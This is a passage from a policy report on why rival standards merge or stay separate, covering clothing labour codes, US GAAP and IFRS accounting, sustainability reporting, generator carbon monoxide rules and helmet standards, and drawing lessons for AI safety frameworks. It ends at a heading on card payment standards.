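A crosswalk is a kind of converter, like a plug adapter. Farrell and Saloner (1992) found in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* that making converters available can worsen an already inefficient market. Choi (1993) summarises their result in *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process*, writing that converters can leave users with less compatibility than they would have had without them. The survey *The Economics of Networks* attributes the harm to buyers who choose the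 inferior technology along with a converter.

*Compatibility and Proprietary Standards*, a study of digital goods, found that competing firms do best by agreeing to offer cheap converters to everyone, unless network effects are very large. The converters reduce price competition, so both firms earn more, and in some circumstances society gains as well. Farrell and Saloner found that a firm that alone controls a technology may instead want to make conversion expensive. A certifier that depends on fees could have either incentive.

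Someone also has to pay for the converter. Choi studied converters that work in both directions, which gives each group of users a reason to wait for the other to buy them. In the simplest version of the model, if users of the older technology are the ones who buy, they wait twice as long as would be best for the two groups together, because they ignore the benefit to the other group. This is less of a problem for management frameworks, because NIST publishes crosswalks itself. But a frontier developer that translated its capability thresholds into a rival's terms would do all the work, and the rival would also benefit.

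### Founders and their supporters

The economic models treat a standard as a product that users choose. They leave out its creators, who may care a lot about whether it survives.

Fransen (2010), in *Minding their own business*, studied eight private organisations that set rules for working conditions in clothing factories. Seven of them competed for the same brands and retailers. The practical case for a common code was strong, because a factory supplying several brands could face several sets of inspections, and the governments and donors funding the organisations disliked the duplication. Yet *Why do private governance organizations not converge*, a 2011 article in *Governance*, described convergence in the industry as "virtually absent".

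Fransen traces the division to a disagreement about control. Some founders wanted companies to run the inspections, while others wanted unions and campaigners to share in running the scheme. Talks between them went badly and left both sides distrustful. Each organisation then hired permanent staff, settled into its own routines and needed money, which gave it an interest in its own survival. The rivalry became quite personal, and in 2006 student campaigners who supported the Worker Rights Consortium attacked a competitor, the Fair Labor Association, with a website that copied the association's design.

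An attempt to bring the codes together reproduced the same division. The Joint Initiative on Corporate Accountability and Workers' Rights, which started in London in 2004, aimed to create a common labour standard and had a research project in Turkey. It brought together five of the organisations and an activist network, the Clean Clothes Campaign, but left out the codes that businesses controlled. One labour advocate said this would "draw a line in the sand" between credible and non-credible approaches. By the time of Fransen's study, the field had split into two loose blocs, and the larger one had less demanding rules.

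Some practices became more alike without a merger. Most of the organisations came to rely on announced factory visits, and many gave companies more time to comply. Fransen calls this convergence "at arm's length", and it is hard to tell whether the organisations copied each other or learned the same lessons separately. Standards can therefore share many rules while keeping separate names, members and budgets.

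Timing could also matter. Some scholars expect rival organisations to develop shared ideas through years of contact. Fransen doubts this, and cites Graeme Auld's argument that organisations find wider cooperation harder once they are established and serving a niche. Auld's cases involve labels that compete for shoppers. Most of the clothing codes don't use such labels, but the clothing organisations grew apart anyway. Most AI frameworks date from 2023 or later, so their sponsors may find it easier to cooperate now than in ten years.

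Whether rival standards merge in an industry depends on more than politics. *Fragmented or Cohesive Transnational Private Regulation of Sustainability Standards*, by Fransen and Conzelmann (2015), finds that private regulation is cohesive for labour standards in electronics and safety in chemicals, but fragmented in forestry and clothing. It attributes the difference to the nature of each industry and the design of the first organisation to set rules there. In AI, NIST's early framework didn't include certification, so ISO/IEC 42001 could offer it without replacing NIST's framework.

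Coffee also has several standards. Manning, Boons and colleagues (2012), in *National contexts matter*, found that differences between consuming countries helped to produce separate schemes such as Fairtrade, UTZ Certified and the Common Code for the Coffee Community. AI frameworks also answer to different national audiences, most clearly in the case of the European code and the White House Accord. *Explaining variation in the multiplicity of private social and environmental* standards compares coffee, forestry and textiles, which started from similar positions and ended with different numbers of standards, and concludes that economic and political explanations complement each other.

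Faveri and colleagues describe a tradeoff for anyone writing a new AI framework. Copying existing rules keeps the field simpler but entrenches those rules, while writing different ones may improve on them but makes the field more complicated. A founder who thinks the existing rules are too weak will probably accept the added complexity, as the Worker Rights Consortium's founders did. Setting up a body to coordinate rival standards may not solve the problem, since Fransen (2015) found that such bodies can end up reproducing the rivalry.

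### Conditions that favour merging

The economic and political accounts together suggest that rival standards are more likely to merge when:

- the same buyers, insurers, investors or regulators judge most of the firms involved, and give little credit for any certificate but the one they prefer
- firms have similar needs, so few of them lose much by giving up the version that suits them best
- a second certificate costs too much for most firms to hold both
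- talks begin before the rival organisations have staff, income and loyal members to protect
- the founders and their supporters agree about who should control the rules and the inspections, and not only about the aims
- a large customer or a government is able to choose one standard, or to break a deadlock between two
- auditors and courts apply the rules evenly enough that a single standard would really mean the same thing everywhere.

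## What happened when accounting standards competed?

Two episodes in accounting test those conditions. Between 2002 and 2012, American and international rule-makers tried and failed to merge two complete sets of accounting standards. Between 2020 and 2022, several rival frameworks for company reporting on sustainability, including exposure to climate change, came together under one board.

### The attempt to merge

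American listed companies prepare their accounts under US GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles). The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, enforces them. About 140 jurisdictions use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in London writes.

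IFRS and US GAAP can produce different profits for the same business. Suppose a company spends $100 million developing a product, $60 million of it after the project has proved feasible. IFRS generally has the company record the $60 million as an asset and write it off over several years. Under US GAAP, most companies would deduct the whole $100 million at once. The company's first-year profit would be $60 million higher under IFRS, apart from any early write-off, and its later profits would be lower. Until 2007, a foreign company listed in the United States had to publish a reconciliation, which listed the adjustments needed to convert its results to US GAAP.

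In a 2014 speech, Cox, who chaired the SEC from 2005 to 2009, described the attempt to remove these differences. In September 2002, after the Enron scandal had shaken confidence in American rules, FASB and the IASB signed the Norwalk Agreement, pledging to make their standards fully compatible "as soon as is practicable". The European Union decided that year to require its listed companies to use IFRS from 2005.

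In November 2007 the SEC stopped requiring foreign companies that used IFRS to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP. The SEC's *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* limited this change to IFRS "as issued by" the IASB, so a company using a version that its own government had altered still had to reconcile.

American adoption of IFRS then looked close. Accounting experts on an advisory board of the publisher Bloomberg BNA called it "virtually inevitable". Participants in a FASB roundtable in January 2008 expected the change to take about five years. Later that year the SEC proposed to let some American companies use IFRS from 2010 if most of their competitors worldwide already did.

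The SEC never adopted the proposal. A 2012 staff report left open whether American companies should ever use IFRS, and the IASB's chairman, Hans Hoogervorst, said that "the era of convergence is coming to an end". The SEC kept the subject on its agenda until 2017 without formally accepting or rejecting the idea.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

Cox blames the experience of working together. Many countries got better rules by switching to IFRS, but the United States already had a mature system, and its companies were used to FASB listening to them. Joint projects gave them less influence. When the two boards proposed a new way to account for leases in 2013, only 102 of 645 comment letters mostly or fully agreed with it, including 16 of the 80 from investors and other users of accounts. People who dislike a proposal are more likely to write in, so opponents were overrepresented in the letters,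 but FASB's Investor Advisory Committee also rejected the plan.

Becker, Daske and colleagues put more weight on party politics, based on interviews and the public records of SEC commissioners. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Political Ideology Stalled SEC’s IFRS Adoption* (2025) summarises their findings. Republican commissioners generally liked giving companies a choice. Democrats tended to see IFRS as deregulation and worried about handing control to a foreign body that did not answer to American regulators. A Senate deadlock left the SEC short of commissioners for months in 2008, and the agency published its proposal only in November, when Barack Obama was about to gain the power to appoint its chair.

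The two explanations fit together. Party control explains why 2008 was a bad time to adopt IFRS, but the SEC had Democratic-appointed chairs for the next eight years and could have rejected it outright. The SEC neither adopted nor rejected IFRS, which suggests that few American companies or investors wanted the change enough to force a decision. Cox holds the same view.

The SEC's 2007 decision may have weakened the case for merging the standards. Foreign companies could now raise money in New York with the accounts they already had, so they lost a strong reason to press for American adoption. The decision worked like a crosswalk that gave only foreign firms full credit for their existing accounts.

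The IASB and FASB issued nearly identical standards on revenue in 2014, but separate standards on leases in 2016. Both lease standards put most leases on the balance sheet. The IASB treats nearly all of them as purchases on credit, so reported costs are higher in the early years, while FASB kept a level annual cost for ordinary leases. Two airlines with the same aircraft leases can therefore report similar debts but different profits.

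### The dispute over the IASB's funding

In September 2025 Paul Atkins, who had voted for the 2007 decision as a commissioner and now chaired the SEC, said the agency might review it if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding". The SEC had cited stable funding as a consideration in 2007. Atkins's complaint was about the IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent, which had set up a second board for sustainability reporting in 2021. He said the accounting board should come before "specious and speculative issues".

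The foundation's finances are mixed. Ho's *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies’ Use of Global Accounting Standards in US* reports that it had revenue of £67.6 million in 2024, 61% of it from contributions. FASB, by contrast, receives fees that federal law requires listed companies to pay. In *“America First” Accounting Standards?* (2025), Davies, who had served on a working group that recommended creating the sustainability board, put the IASB's reserves at close to £50 million and called the speech a warning shot. Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026) reports that the foundation returned to a surplus of £1.7 million in 2025 after cutting costs.

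The IFRS Foundation's (2026) five-year plan, published in August, gives Atkins's concern some support. The sustainability board has funding arranged through to 2031, while the accounting board may draw on its reserves until it has a lasting source of income. But the boards are funded separately, so this doesn't show that one has taken money from the other. Both are to shrink to ten members from 2028. The foundation's chair of trustees blamed part of the shortage on EU contributions that had not kept pace with inflation.

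By mid-2026 the SEC had not restored the reconciliation. In December 2025 its chief accountant called for as much "cooperation and convergence" between the boards as possible, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chief Accountant Stresses Global Collaboration on Standards* (2025). A separate SEC review could narrow the definition of a "foreign private issuer", the legal category that carries the right to use IFRS. Pinsent Masons' *SEC proposals suggest forthcoming changes for the foreign private issuer regime* notes that most of these companies' shares now trade almost entirely in the United States, and that by 2023 their most common place of incorporation was the Cayman Islands. Companies that fell outside a narrower definition would have to use US GAAP, even if the 2007 rule stayed in force.

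### The case for letting firms choose

Economists had already debated the question raised by the SEC's abandoned proposal, whether American companies should be free to pick either set of rules. *Why Not Allow the FASB and IASB Standards to Compete* (Sunder and Dye, 2001) sets out seven arguments on each side.

Most of the disagreement is about whether investors can judge the rules. Opponents of choice fear a "race to the bottom", in which managers pick whichever rules flatter their results and standard-setting boards loosen their standards to keep them. Supporters reply that a company signals it has little to hide by picking stricter rules, and that investors can charge other companies more for capital. Standards would then become more efficient, because boards with poor rules would lose companies. This fails if most users of accounts can't follow the technical issues, as opponents also argue.

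Both sides of the debate worried about capture. Opponents of choice warned that the IASB might reach deadlock, be captured by interests hostile to business, or water down its standards to win international acceptance, which would make it easier for managers to manipulate earnings. Supporters thought that a rival would protect companies from a board controlled by narrow interests. They also expected competition to shield the boards from lobbying, presumably because a pressure group gains less by winning over one board when companies can move to the other.

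Supporters of a single set of standards also argued that FASB had long experience and worldwide standing, that experiments with new rules are expensive, and that a single set saves everyone from learning two. Supporters of competition argued that two sets could serve different kinds of company and suit global businesses better, and they doubted that choice would sacrifice the network benefits.

Ray (2012), in *One Size Fits All?*, models how well accounting standards fit firms. Standards and firms are points on a line, and a firm at x has a compliance cost of (s − x)² under a standard at s. With one standard in the best place, the average cost equals σ², the variance of the firms' positions. If those positions follow a bell curve and each firm picks the nearer of two well-placed standards, the average falls to about 0.36σ². A third standard lowers it to about 0.19σ². Most of the gain comes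 from the second standard, while investors have to learn each additional standard.

Ray concludes that one standard is better when investors differ a lot, and several are better when firms differ a lot. The six developers that signed the White House Accord do similar work, so a second standard would save them little. Hospitals, banks and retailers differ much more. But Ray assumes a regulator who wants the best for society, so the model can't show whether competition prevents capture.

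### Three cases of competition

The cleanest test of letting firms choose between the two sets of accounting rules comes from Germany. Firms on the New Market, a Frankfurt exchange segment for young growth companies, had to report under either US GAAP or International Accounting Standards, the predecessor of IFRS. They all faced the same listing rules, trading system and enforcement, so Christian Leuz used them in a 2003 study to separate the effect of the standards from that of national institutions.

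Leuz compared the firms' bid-ask spreads, the gap between the prices at which a dealer buys and sells a share. Dealers widen the gap when they fear that other traders know more than they do, so better accounts should narrow it. Leuz also compared share turnover, which tends to rise when investors are confident they are trading on equal terms. The differences between the two groups of firms were small and statistically insignificant, and tests on analysts' forecasts and the pricing of new share issues gave similar results.

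The result is evidence against the fear that firms will use a choice of standards to hide bad news, at least when both standards are demanding. The firms chose their own standard, so a weak one could have attracted weak firms and produced a visible gap. But Leuz compared two good sets of rules under one enforcer, so the study can't show what would happen if one set were lax or enforcement differed. It also compared the two sets only with each other, not with an absolute level of honesty. The exchange closed the New Market in 2003, after a collapse in share prices and several accounting scandals.

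In Ray's survey of later research, some studies found that adopting international standards made capital cheaper or trading easier, while others found no change or a worse result. Firms under the same standards also report quite differently from country to country, which many researchers attribute to local law, enforcement and managers' incentives.

From 1981 to 1998, Canada had two rival accounting standard setters, the established Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants and a newcomer, the Accounting Standards Authority of Canada. Richardson (2011), in *Regulatory competition in accounting*, sees the case as a rare chance to examine Sunder's proposal that firms should choose the standards that reflect their business and give them the cheapest capital. The two bodies competed largely in name only, because a new standard setter faces many obstacles to entering an established body's field.

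Legal recognition was an obvious obstacle. Canadian securities regulators and federal company law had recognised the institute's handbook as the source of accepted accounting principles since the 1970s, so a company could not meet its legal duties with the newcomer's rules alone. The Canadian case therefore shows that allowing a second standard setter to exist is not enough to create competition, but it offers little evidence about which standards companies would have preferred.

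The best-known success for competition between standards comes from telecommunications, not accounting. In *Monopoly versus Competition in Setting Accounting Standards*, Jamal and Sunder (2014) describe how a group of volunteers wrote standards to compete with those of the International Telecommunication Union, the official monopolist that governments had authorised to set telephone standards. They credit this competition with free video calls over the internet and large cost savings.

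Telephone users, though, know within seconds whether a call has connected, and they abandon a standard that works badly. Investors may need years to learn that a company's accounts misled them. Safety rules are even harder to judge, because a firm with poor controls may go a long time without an accident, and the people it eventually harms may never have been its customers.

### How the sustainability frameworks merged

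Sustainability reporting had many more standard-setters than financial accounting. Companies could choose among the standards of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), the International Integrated Reporting Council and the Climate Disclosure Standards Board, among others. They also answered questionnaires from CDP, a charity that collects environmental data.

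In September 2020 these five organisations jointly stated that they intended to work together, and the IFRS Foundation began consulting on whether to create a sustainability board. The SASB and the reporting council merged in June 2021. The foundation announced its International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) at the Glasgow climate summit that November, and by August 2022 it had absorbed the merged body and the Climate Disclosure Standards Board. The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023.

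Davies writes that companies were demanding to know exactly which data to publish. Large investors wanted figures they could compare, and IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, publicly backed the plan in 2021. The foundation stood to gain a wider role, but it already had working relations with regulators in most of the world, which the smaller organisations lacked.

The merging organisations also had relatively little to lose. They were small, they depended on outside funding, and most of their users used their standards voluntarily. All of them wrote mainly for investors, so they could agree on what a report was for, while the founders of the clothing codes never had that much in common. The ISSB kept the SASB's industry standards in use as guidance, so companies that had adopted them did not have to start again.

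GRI stayed outside the ISSB. Its standards cover how a company affects people and the environment, for an audience that includes workers and local communities, while the ISSB's cover how sustainability matters affect the company's finances. The two signed a cooperation agreement in March 2022 but kept separate standards. A factory that pollutes a river might have a lot to report under GRI's standards and very little under the ISSB's if nobody is likely to make it pay for the damage.

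The EU also wrote its own standards, which cover both questions (double materiality). It has since moved to reduce their burden through a package called the Omnibus, and the IFRS Foundation (2025) saw both opportunities and risks in this for the ISSB. The United States has adopted neither approach, and Atkins objects to both. More than 45 jurisdictions were using ISSB standards by August 2026, but the foundation expected companies in only 18 of them to be issuing reports by 2027.

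The consolidation was quick because it did not address the deepest disagreement. It merged the frameworks that already served investors, which made clearer the distinction between serving investors and serving everyone else.

### The conditions for merging

| Condition | US GAAP and IFRS | Sustainability frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| The same people judge most firms | Partly: global investors do, but many US companies rely on American ones | Largely, for the frameworks that merged |
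| Firms give up little | No for US companies, whose systems and staff used GAAP | Yes: few rules had legal force |
| Following two sets is costly | Yes, but the SEC removed the cost for foreign firms in 2007 | Yes, and companies complained |
| Talks start early | No: FASB dates from 1973 | Partly: the organisations that merged were 10 to 15 years old and small |
| Founders agree on purpose and control | No: American critics wanted a body that answered to them | Yes among the investor-focused groups, no with GRI or the EU |
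| A powerful body can choose | The SEC could, but never decided | IOSCO backed one board |
| Enforcement is even | No: it varies by country | Unclear, because each jurisdiction decides what to require |

Companies complained about duplication in both cases, so cost alone doesn't distinguish them. The larger differences are how much the parties had to give up and whether a regulator took a side. The table covers only two episodes, and other explanations are possible, such as the unusual public attention to climate change in 2021.

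### What carries over to AI

Mutual acceptance seems to be a stable alternative to merging standards. For nearly two decades, the United States has accepted accounts prepared under two sets of standards, each used by a different group of companies. Colorado's original AI Act similarly recognized both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

In Ho's article, the accounting analyst Jack Ciesielski describes a drawback of mutual acceptance. The old annual reconciliations showed how far apart the two sets of results were. When the SEC stopped requiring them, investors lost the best evidence of whether the standards were converging in practice. An AI regulator that accepts two developers' tests as equivalent could lose the same kind of evidence, unless it occasionally has both tests run on one model and publishes the results.

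The accounting cases also suggest that AI frameworks will be easier to combine while they have little legal status. Changing accounting standards meant that the SEC would share control over rules with legal force, which Democratic commissioners resisted. Most AI frameworks are closer to the SASB's position in 2020. That will change in Europe as harmonised standards arrive, because a firm that follows one is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. A rival framework, however good, may then struggle to attract European firms for the same reason the Canadian newcomer failed.

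The comparison is also limited because accounting standards have legal force. Listed companies must publish accounts, an outside auditor must check them, and in the United States the SEC can punish a company that misstates them. Even so, firms in different countries apply the same accounting standard differently. An AI framework without compulsory audits or public results would leave more room for variation, so outsiders would learn less from a shared AI framework than from a shared accounting standard. The German result is little reassurance, because the New Market had one set of listing rules and one enforcer, and the frontier developers have neither.

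The argument that firms will choose strict rules to reassure investors is also weaker for AI. An investor who distrusts a company's accounts can sell the shares or demand a better return, which gives the company a reason to report honestly. People at risk from an AI-assisted cyberattack usually have no such dealings with the model's developer. Insurers, large customers and courts could pass some of that risk back to the developer, but only if they can tell a strict framework from a lax one.

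## What happened when product safety standards competed?

Outsiders can tell a strict standard from a lax one more easily when they can count injuries and test products. In the United States, this has sometimes let officials settle competition between private safety standards, though not always quickly. Two standards for portable generators have competed since 2018, and the government has yet to finish a rule that would combine them. Congress ended competition between bicycle helmet standards by ordering a single one. In electrical testing, a federal programme kept one organisation's standards but let rival organisations test products against them.

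### Two standards for generator exhaust

Many households run portable generators during power cuts. The exhaust contains carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that people can't see or smell. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) recorded at least 1,332 deaths from generator exhaust between 2004 and 2021, according to its *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023).

CPSC started work on a rule for generator emissions in 2006. In November 2016 it proposed limits that would have cut emissions by about 75% for the smallest generators and 90% for the largest. ProPublica's *The Trump Administration Is Scuttling a Rule That Would Save People* reports that manufacturers had lobbied hard against regulation and had argued that such changes would cost too much and that they lacked the technology.

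Two private organizations then wrote carbon monoxide requirements into their generator standards. UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, writes safety standards and tests products. It had convened a panel on generators in 2002, and in January 2018 published an edition of its standard, UL 2201, with carbon monoxide limits. The Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA) began drafting its own requirements in late 2016 and added them to its standard, G300, in April 2018.

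The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved both standards. ANSI checks whether the drafters followed a fair procedure. This is useful, since manufacturers have ended up in court for packing a standards meeting to keep out a rival product, but buyers couldn't use ANSI's approval to tell which generator was safer.

The table compares the 2018 editions with the rule that CPSC proposed in 2023. Gas concentrations are in parts per million (ppm).

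| | UL 2201 | PGMA G300 | CPSC's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on emissions | 150 grams an hour | None | 150 grams an hour |
| Shut-off: ten-minute average | 150 ppm | 400 ppm | 150 ppm |
| Shut-off: any single reading | 400 ppm | 800 ppm | 400 ppm |
| Where testers measure the gas | 1 foot above the generator | 1 to 2 inches above | 1 foot above |
| Shut-off system detects its own faults | Not required | Required | Required |
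| Durability tests for the shut-off system | None | Taken from UL's standard for household alarms | Same as G300 |
| Warning after a shut-off | None | Red indicator | Red light |

A shut-off triggers only once carbon monoxide has collected around the generator. It doesn't remove the gas already in the house, and in most of NIST's test-house experiments, the level in an occupant's blood would have peaked hours after the generator stopped. A generator running outdoors near an open window may never trip its sensor while gas accumulates inside. Limiting emissions helps in both situations.

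### Comparing the standards

CPSC asked NIST to help estimate how many deaths each standard would have prevented. The agencies recreated the circumstances of 511 deaths at homes between 2004 and 2012, using software that models how gas moves through a building. Their roughly 140,000 simulations covered 37 house designs, three detached garages and 28 kinds of weather. They estimated that generators meeting G300 would have prevented about 87% of the deaths, leaving 69, and that generators meeting UL 2201 would have prevented nearly all of them.

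CPSC published its plan for the simulations in 2019 and revised it in 2020 after public comment, so manufacturers could dispute the method before anyone knew the results. The simulations assume, however, that every shut-off system works, even though UL 2201 has no requirements for how manufacturers build one. They may also overstate G300's effectiveness, because generators running outdoors caused 2% of the simulated deaths but 6% of recorded deaths.

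A product can also fail in ways that a simulation leaves out. In November 2026, the testing organisation Consumer Reports found that the shut-off on one A-iPower generator had failed, according to *Consumer Reports Just Found A Major Safety Issue With This Inverter Generator* (O'Neill, 2026).

Manufacturers give higher figures for G300. PGMA credits the 2018 sensor requirements with a 99% reduction in fatalities, according to Lift & Access' *PGMA Highlights CO Safety for Portable Generators* (2026). Champion Power Equipment's *#GenerateAction* (2024) puts the protection at 98.3% of incidents. These figures can only apply to generators that meet the standard, because total deaths did not fall after 2018. CPSC's records show 95 deaths in 2019 and 103 in 2020, and the 2020 count is likely to rise.

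One reason is that most new generators met neither standard. CPSC estimated that 30% of them complied with G300's shut-off requirements in 2022, including 5% that also met UL's emissions limit. PGMA reported that over 68% of its members' shipments complied with G300. Its members account for a large share of sales but are a small fraction of manufacturers, while CPSC's estimate covers the whole market.

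Adoption matters as much as strictness, as CPSC's figures make clear. If every generator in use matched the mix on sale in 2022, the share of deaths averted would be roughly

(5% × 100%) + (25% × 87%) ≈ 27%

The first term covers generators that met both standards, and the second covers those that met only G300. G300 alone would account for about 22 of the 27 percentage points, despite being the weaker standard. UL 2201 would need 87% adoption to prevent as many deaths as universal adoption of G300. The calculation assumes that people who buy compliant generators face the same dangers as everyone else, which may be wrong if careful owners seek out safer machines.

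### The test of adequacy and compliance

CPSC can't simply impose the better standard. Since 1981, US law has required it to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule if compliance with that standard is likely to eliminate or "adequately reduce" the risk of injury and "substantial compliance" is likely. To issue a final rule where industry has adopted and implemented a voluntary standard, CPSC must find that at least one of these conditions is not met.

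The law doesn't define either phrase as a percentage. At the 2017–2019 rate of 85 deaths a year, averting 87% of deaths would still leave about 11 a year. CPSC concluded that G300 failed on both counts. UL 2201 performed far better in the simulations, but few manufacturers followed it, and CPSC found its treatment of the shut-off system inadequate. Champion's campaign argues that CPSC ignored a widely adopted standard that already worked.

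The test gives an industry a good reason to write a standard and follow it, because doing both can prevent a government mandate. It also rewards a standard that is only just good enough. PGMA has used G300 to oppose regulation, urging the public in *Portable Generator Manufacturers’ Association Voices Concerns Over Proposed Regulatory Changes* to lobby against a federal mandate and for continued support of G300.

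That isn't enough to prove capture, since G300 dealt with tampering and sensor faults that UL's panel had left out. But without the stricter UL 2201 to simulate, CPSC would have found it harder to show how much safety was lost to G300's weaker limits and what the manufacturers could have required.

### The proposed rule and its delay

In April 2023 CPSC's commissioners voted 4–0 to propose a rule that combined the two standards. It took the emissions limit and shut-off levels from UL 2201, and most of the requirements for building and testing the shut-off system from G300. It also changed some details. For example, it required the warning to be a light at least 0.4 inches across, because G300 allowed an unlit indicator of any size. CPSC expected the rule to prevent 2,148 deaths over 30 years and to produce more than $7 in benefits for each $1 of cost.

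Manufacturers tightened G300 later that year. The 2023 edition lowered the limit for a single reading from 800 ppm to 600, halfway to UL's limit, but kept the ten-minute average at 400, according to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2024). Both times, PGMA acted when CPSC had recently proposed a rule or was about to, which suggests that the threat of regulation influenced it. The threat can't explain everything, because UL's panel had been working since 2002, though it too published its limits only after the 2016 proposal.

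The generator rule remained unfinished in 2026. It was one of only three new product standards in CPSC's plan for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Plan, White House Re-Submits Commission Nominee* (2026). As of November 2025, CPSC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* listed the rule at the final-rule stage and scheduled the next step, a notice about the supporting data, for May 2026. But CPSC's *Federal Register Notices* lists nothing on generators between 20 April and 6 August.

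One option CPSC listed was to let manufacturers choose between UL 2201 and the 2023 edition of G300. Most would presumably choose G300, which they already follow more often. That would raise adoption but leave UL's emissions limit voluntary.

The threat of a rule has also become less credible. President Trump dismissed three CPSC commissioners in May 2025, and the agency later withdrew proposed rules on table saws, off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Product Safety Proposed Rules Withdrawn*, 2025). It did not withdraw the generator rule, but manufacturers have less to fear from it than they did in 2023.

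CPSC is still willing to choose between standards in other fields. In June 2026 it proposed to make modified versions of UL's standards mandatory for the batteries of electric bicycles and scooters. The proposal does not recognise the European standards that some brands use, according to Bicycle Retailer (2026). CPSC had found that many provisions of the voluntary standards were adequate but that manufacturers did not substantially comply with them. The estimated benefits and costs are less favourable than those for generators. CPSC's main estimate of annual benefits was about $100 million, against costs of $155 million, though its upper estimate of the benefits was $580 million.

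### Bicycle helmets

By the early 1990s, several private standards covered bicycle helmets. All used the same basic test, in which a laboratory straps a helmet to a metal head containing an instrument, drops it onto an anvil, and measures how abruptly the head stops. They differed in how hard the impact was. ANSI's 1984 standard used a drop of one metre. The Snell Memorial Foundation, a non-profit that tests helmets, and ASTM, an organisation that writes technical standards, both used two metres onto a flat anvil, which doubles the energy the helmet has to absorb.

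The standards also differed in how compliance was checked, though shoppers would have seen a sticker either way. Snell tested helmets itself and bought more from shops to see whether production models still passed, while manufacturers could declare that their own helmets met ANSI's standard.

Congress passed the Children's Bicycle Helmet Safety Act of 1994, which required new helmets from March 1995 to meet at least one of the ANSI, Snell or ASTM standards, or another that CPSC approved. This set a legal minimum within months, because manufacturers could use standards they already knew. But the minimum was only as strict as the weakest standard on the list, so a helmet that passed the one-metre test was as legal as one that passed at two metres.

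Congress made this choice temporary. It required CPSC to review the private standards and write a single one based on them, with added protection for children and against helmets coming off in a crash. It also exempted this work from the usual procedures for product rules, including the test of adequacy and compliance. CPSC published the standard in March 1998, and it applied to helmets made from March 1999. The standard used the same drop heights as ASTM's, two metres onto a flat anvil and 1.2 metres onto curved and kerb-shaped ones.

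The helmet standard took effect less than five years after the law passed, while CPSC has been working on generators for twenty years. Helmets were an easier problem because the private standards shared a test and differed mainly in its severity, whereas UL and PGMA disagreed about whether to limit emissions at all. But Congress also ordered CPSC to produce a single helmet standard and removed the legal argument that manufacturers have used against the generator rule.

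The federal standard settled the minimum requirement, but private schemes continued to go beyond it. Snell kept a stricter standard, with a 2.2-metre drop. Since 2018, researchers at Virginia Tech have published ratings that also account for how violently an impact twists the head, which the federal test doesn't measure. A single standard can fall behind the science, and these schemes have made that easier to see.

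### From competing standards to competing laboratories

UL had a much stronger position in electrical safety than in generators. Fire insurers backed its early work in the 1890s, and it later wrote most American safety standards for electrical products and tested the products too. Federal workplace safety rules reinforced its position by naming only UL and Factory Mutual, a laboratory owned by insurers, as acceptable testers for much electrical equipment.

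In 1988, after a legal challenge from MET, a smaller laboratory, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began letting any laboratory apply to become a nationally recognised testing laboratory. An applicant must show that it can carry out the tests, inspects factories after approving their products, is independent of manufacturers, and handles complaints fairly. OSHA recognises each laboratory for particular standards and audits its work.

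A company that makes factory equipment can therefore choose among UL, Intertek, the Canadian group CSA and others. Each laboratory puts its own mark on the product, but they generally test against the same standard, often one that UL wrote. They compete on price, speed and service, and none can attract clients by offering easier rules. UL has since separated standards writing from testing. A non-profit now writes the standards, and UL Solutions, a company listed on the stock market since 2024, sells testing.

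Laboratories could still compete by being lenient, since the manufacturer chooses and pays them. OSHA's recognition is meant to prevent this, but competing assessors have failed elsewhere, including in Europe, where one certified the maker of the fraudulent PIP breast implants. A mark is also useful only if buyers can trust it, and in May 2026 CPSC asked for information about counterfeit certification marks.

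Standards can compete separately from the laboratories that test products against them. Intertek, which competes with UL in testing, certifies generators to PGMA's G300 standard, which competes with UL's own. Intertek told clients that it would withdraw reports not updated to the 2023 edition of G300 by 1 January 2026. The 2018 edition required the gas sensor to carry either UL's mark or an equivalent from another recognised laboratory.

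OSHA had established standards to work with before it admitted more testers, whereas the White House Accord puts the auditors first.

### Could anyone run the same comparison for AI?

CPSC could compare two standards because it had a record of deaths, numerical limits in the standards, and technical help with testing. Some of these are available for some uses of AI. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 apply to hospitals, which could collect past cases and check how often patient-ranking software made a dangerous mistake. But neither framework limits the error rate, so researchers couldn't rerun the cases under each and count the harm it would have prevented. They would first have to study how hospitals that follow each framework perform.

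For frontier models, the simulated network attack comes closest to the generator simulations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, could run it on every developer's model only if the developers consented, and it can't write a binding rule if the results are poor. The European Commission has legal powers over the same developers, so its position is more like CPSC's.

Adoption would also need to be measured properly. PGMA's 68% and CPSC's 30% estimates of compliance with G300 differ largely because their denominators differ. Surveys of AI frameworks have the same problem when they count companies that say they use NIST's framework without establishing how many systems it covers or what they changed.

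Each part of CPSC's legal test would be hard to apply in a different area of AI. Among thousands of hospitals and banks, officials would struggle to show substantial compliance with any framework. Among frontier developers, six signatures on the Accord could immediately look like nearly full compliance, so a decision would depend almost entirely on whether the framework adequately reduced the risk. Product safety law requires the regulator to show that it doesn't. CPSC could do that with evidence from 511 deaths and a simulation, but a regulator worried about a first AI-assisted biological attack would have no comparable evidence, so the same test would leave the voluntary framework in place.

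## What happened when cybersecurity standards competed?

Cybersecurity regulators rarely have evidence as good as CPSC's record of generator deaths, because firms keep many breaches quiet and attackers keep changing their methods. Competition between security standards has had three results. Five payment card companies merged their standards. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is used alongside two kinds of audit that buyers ask for. American regulators have issued more than a hundred sets of rules, many of them overlapping, and made little progress in reconciling them.

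### One standard for card payments

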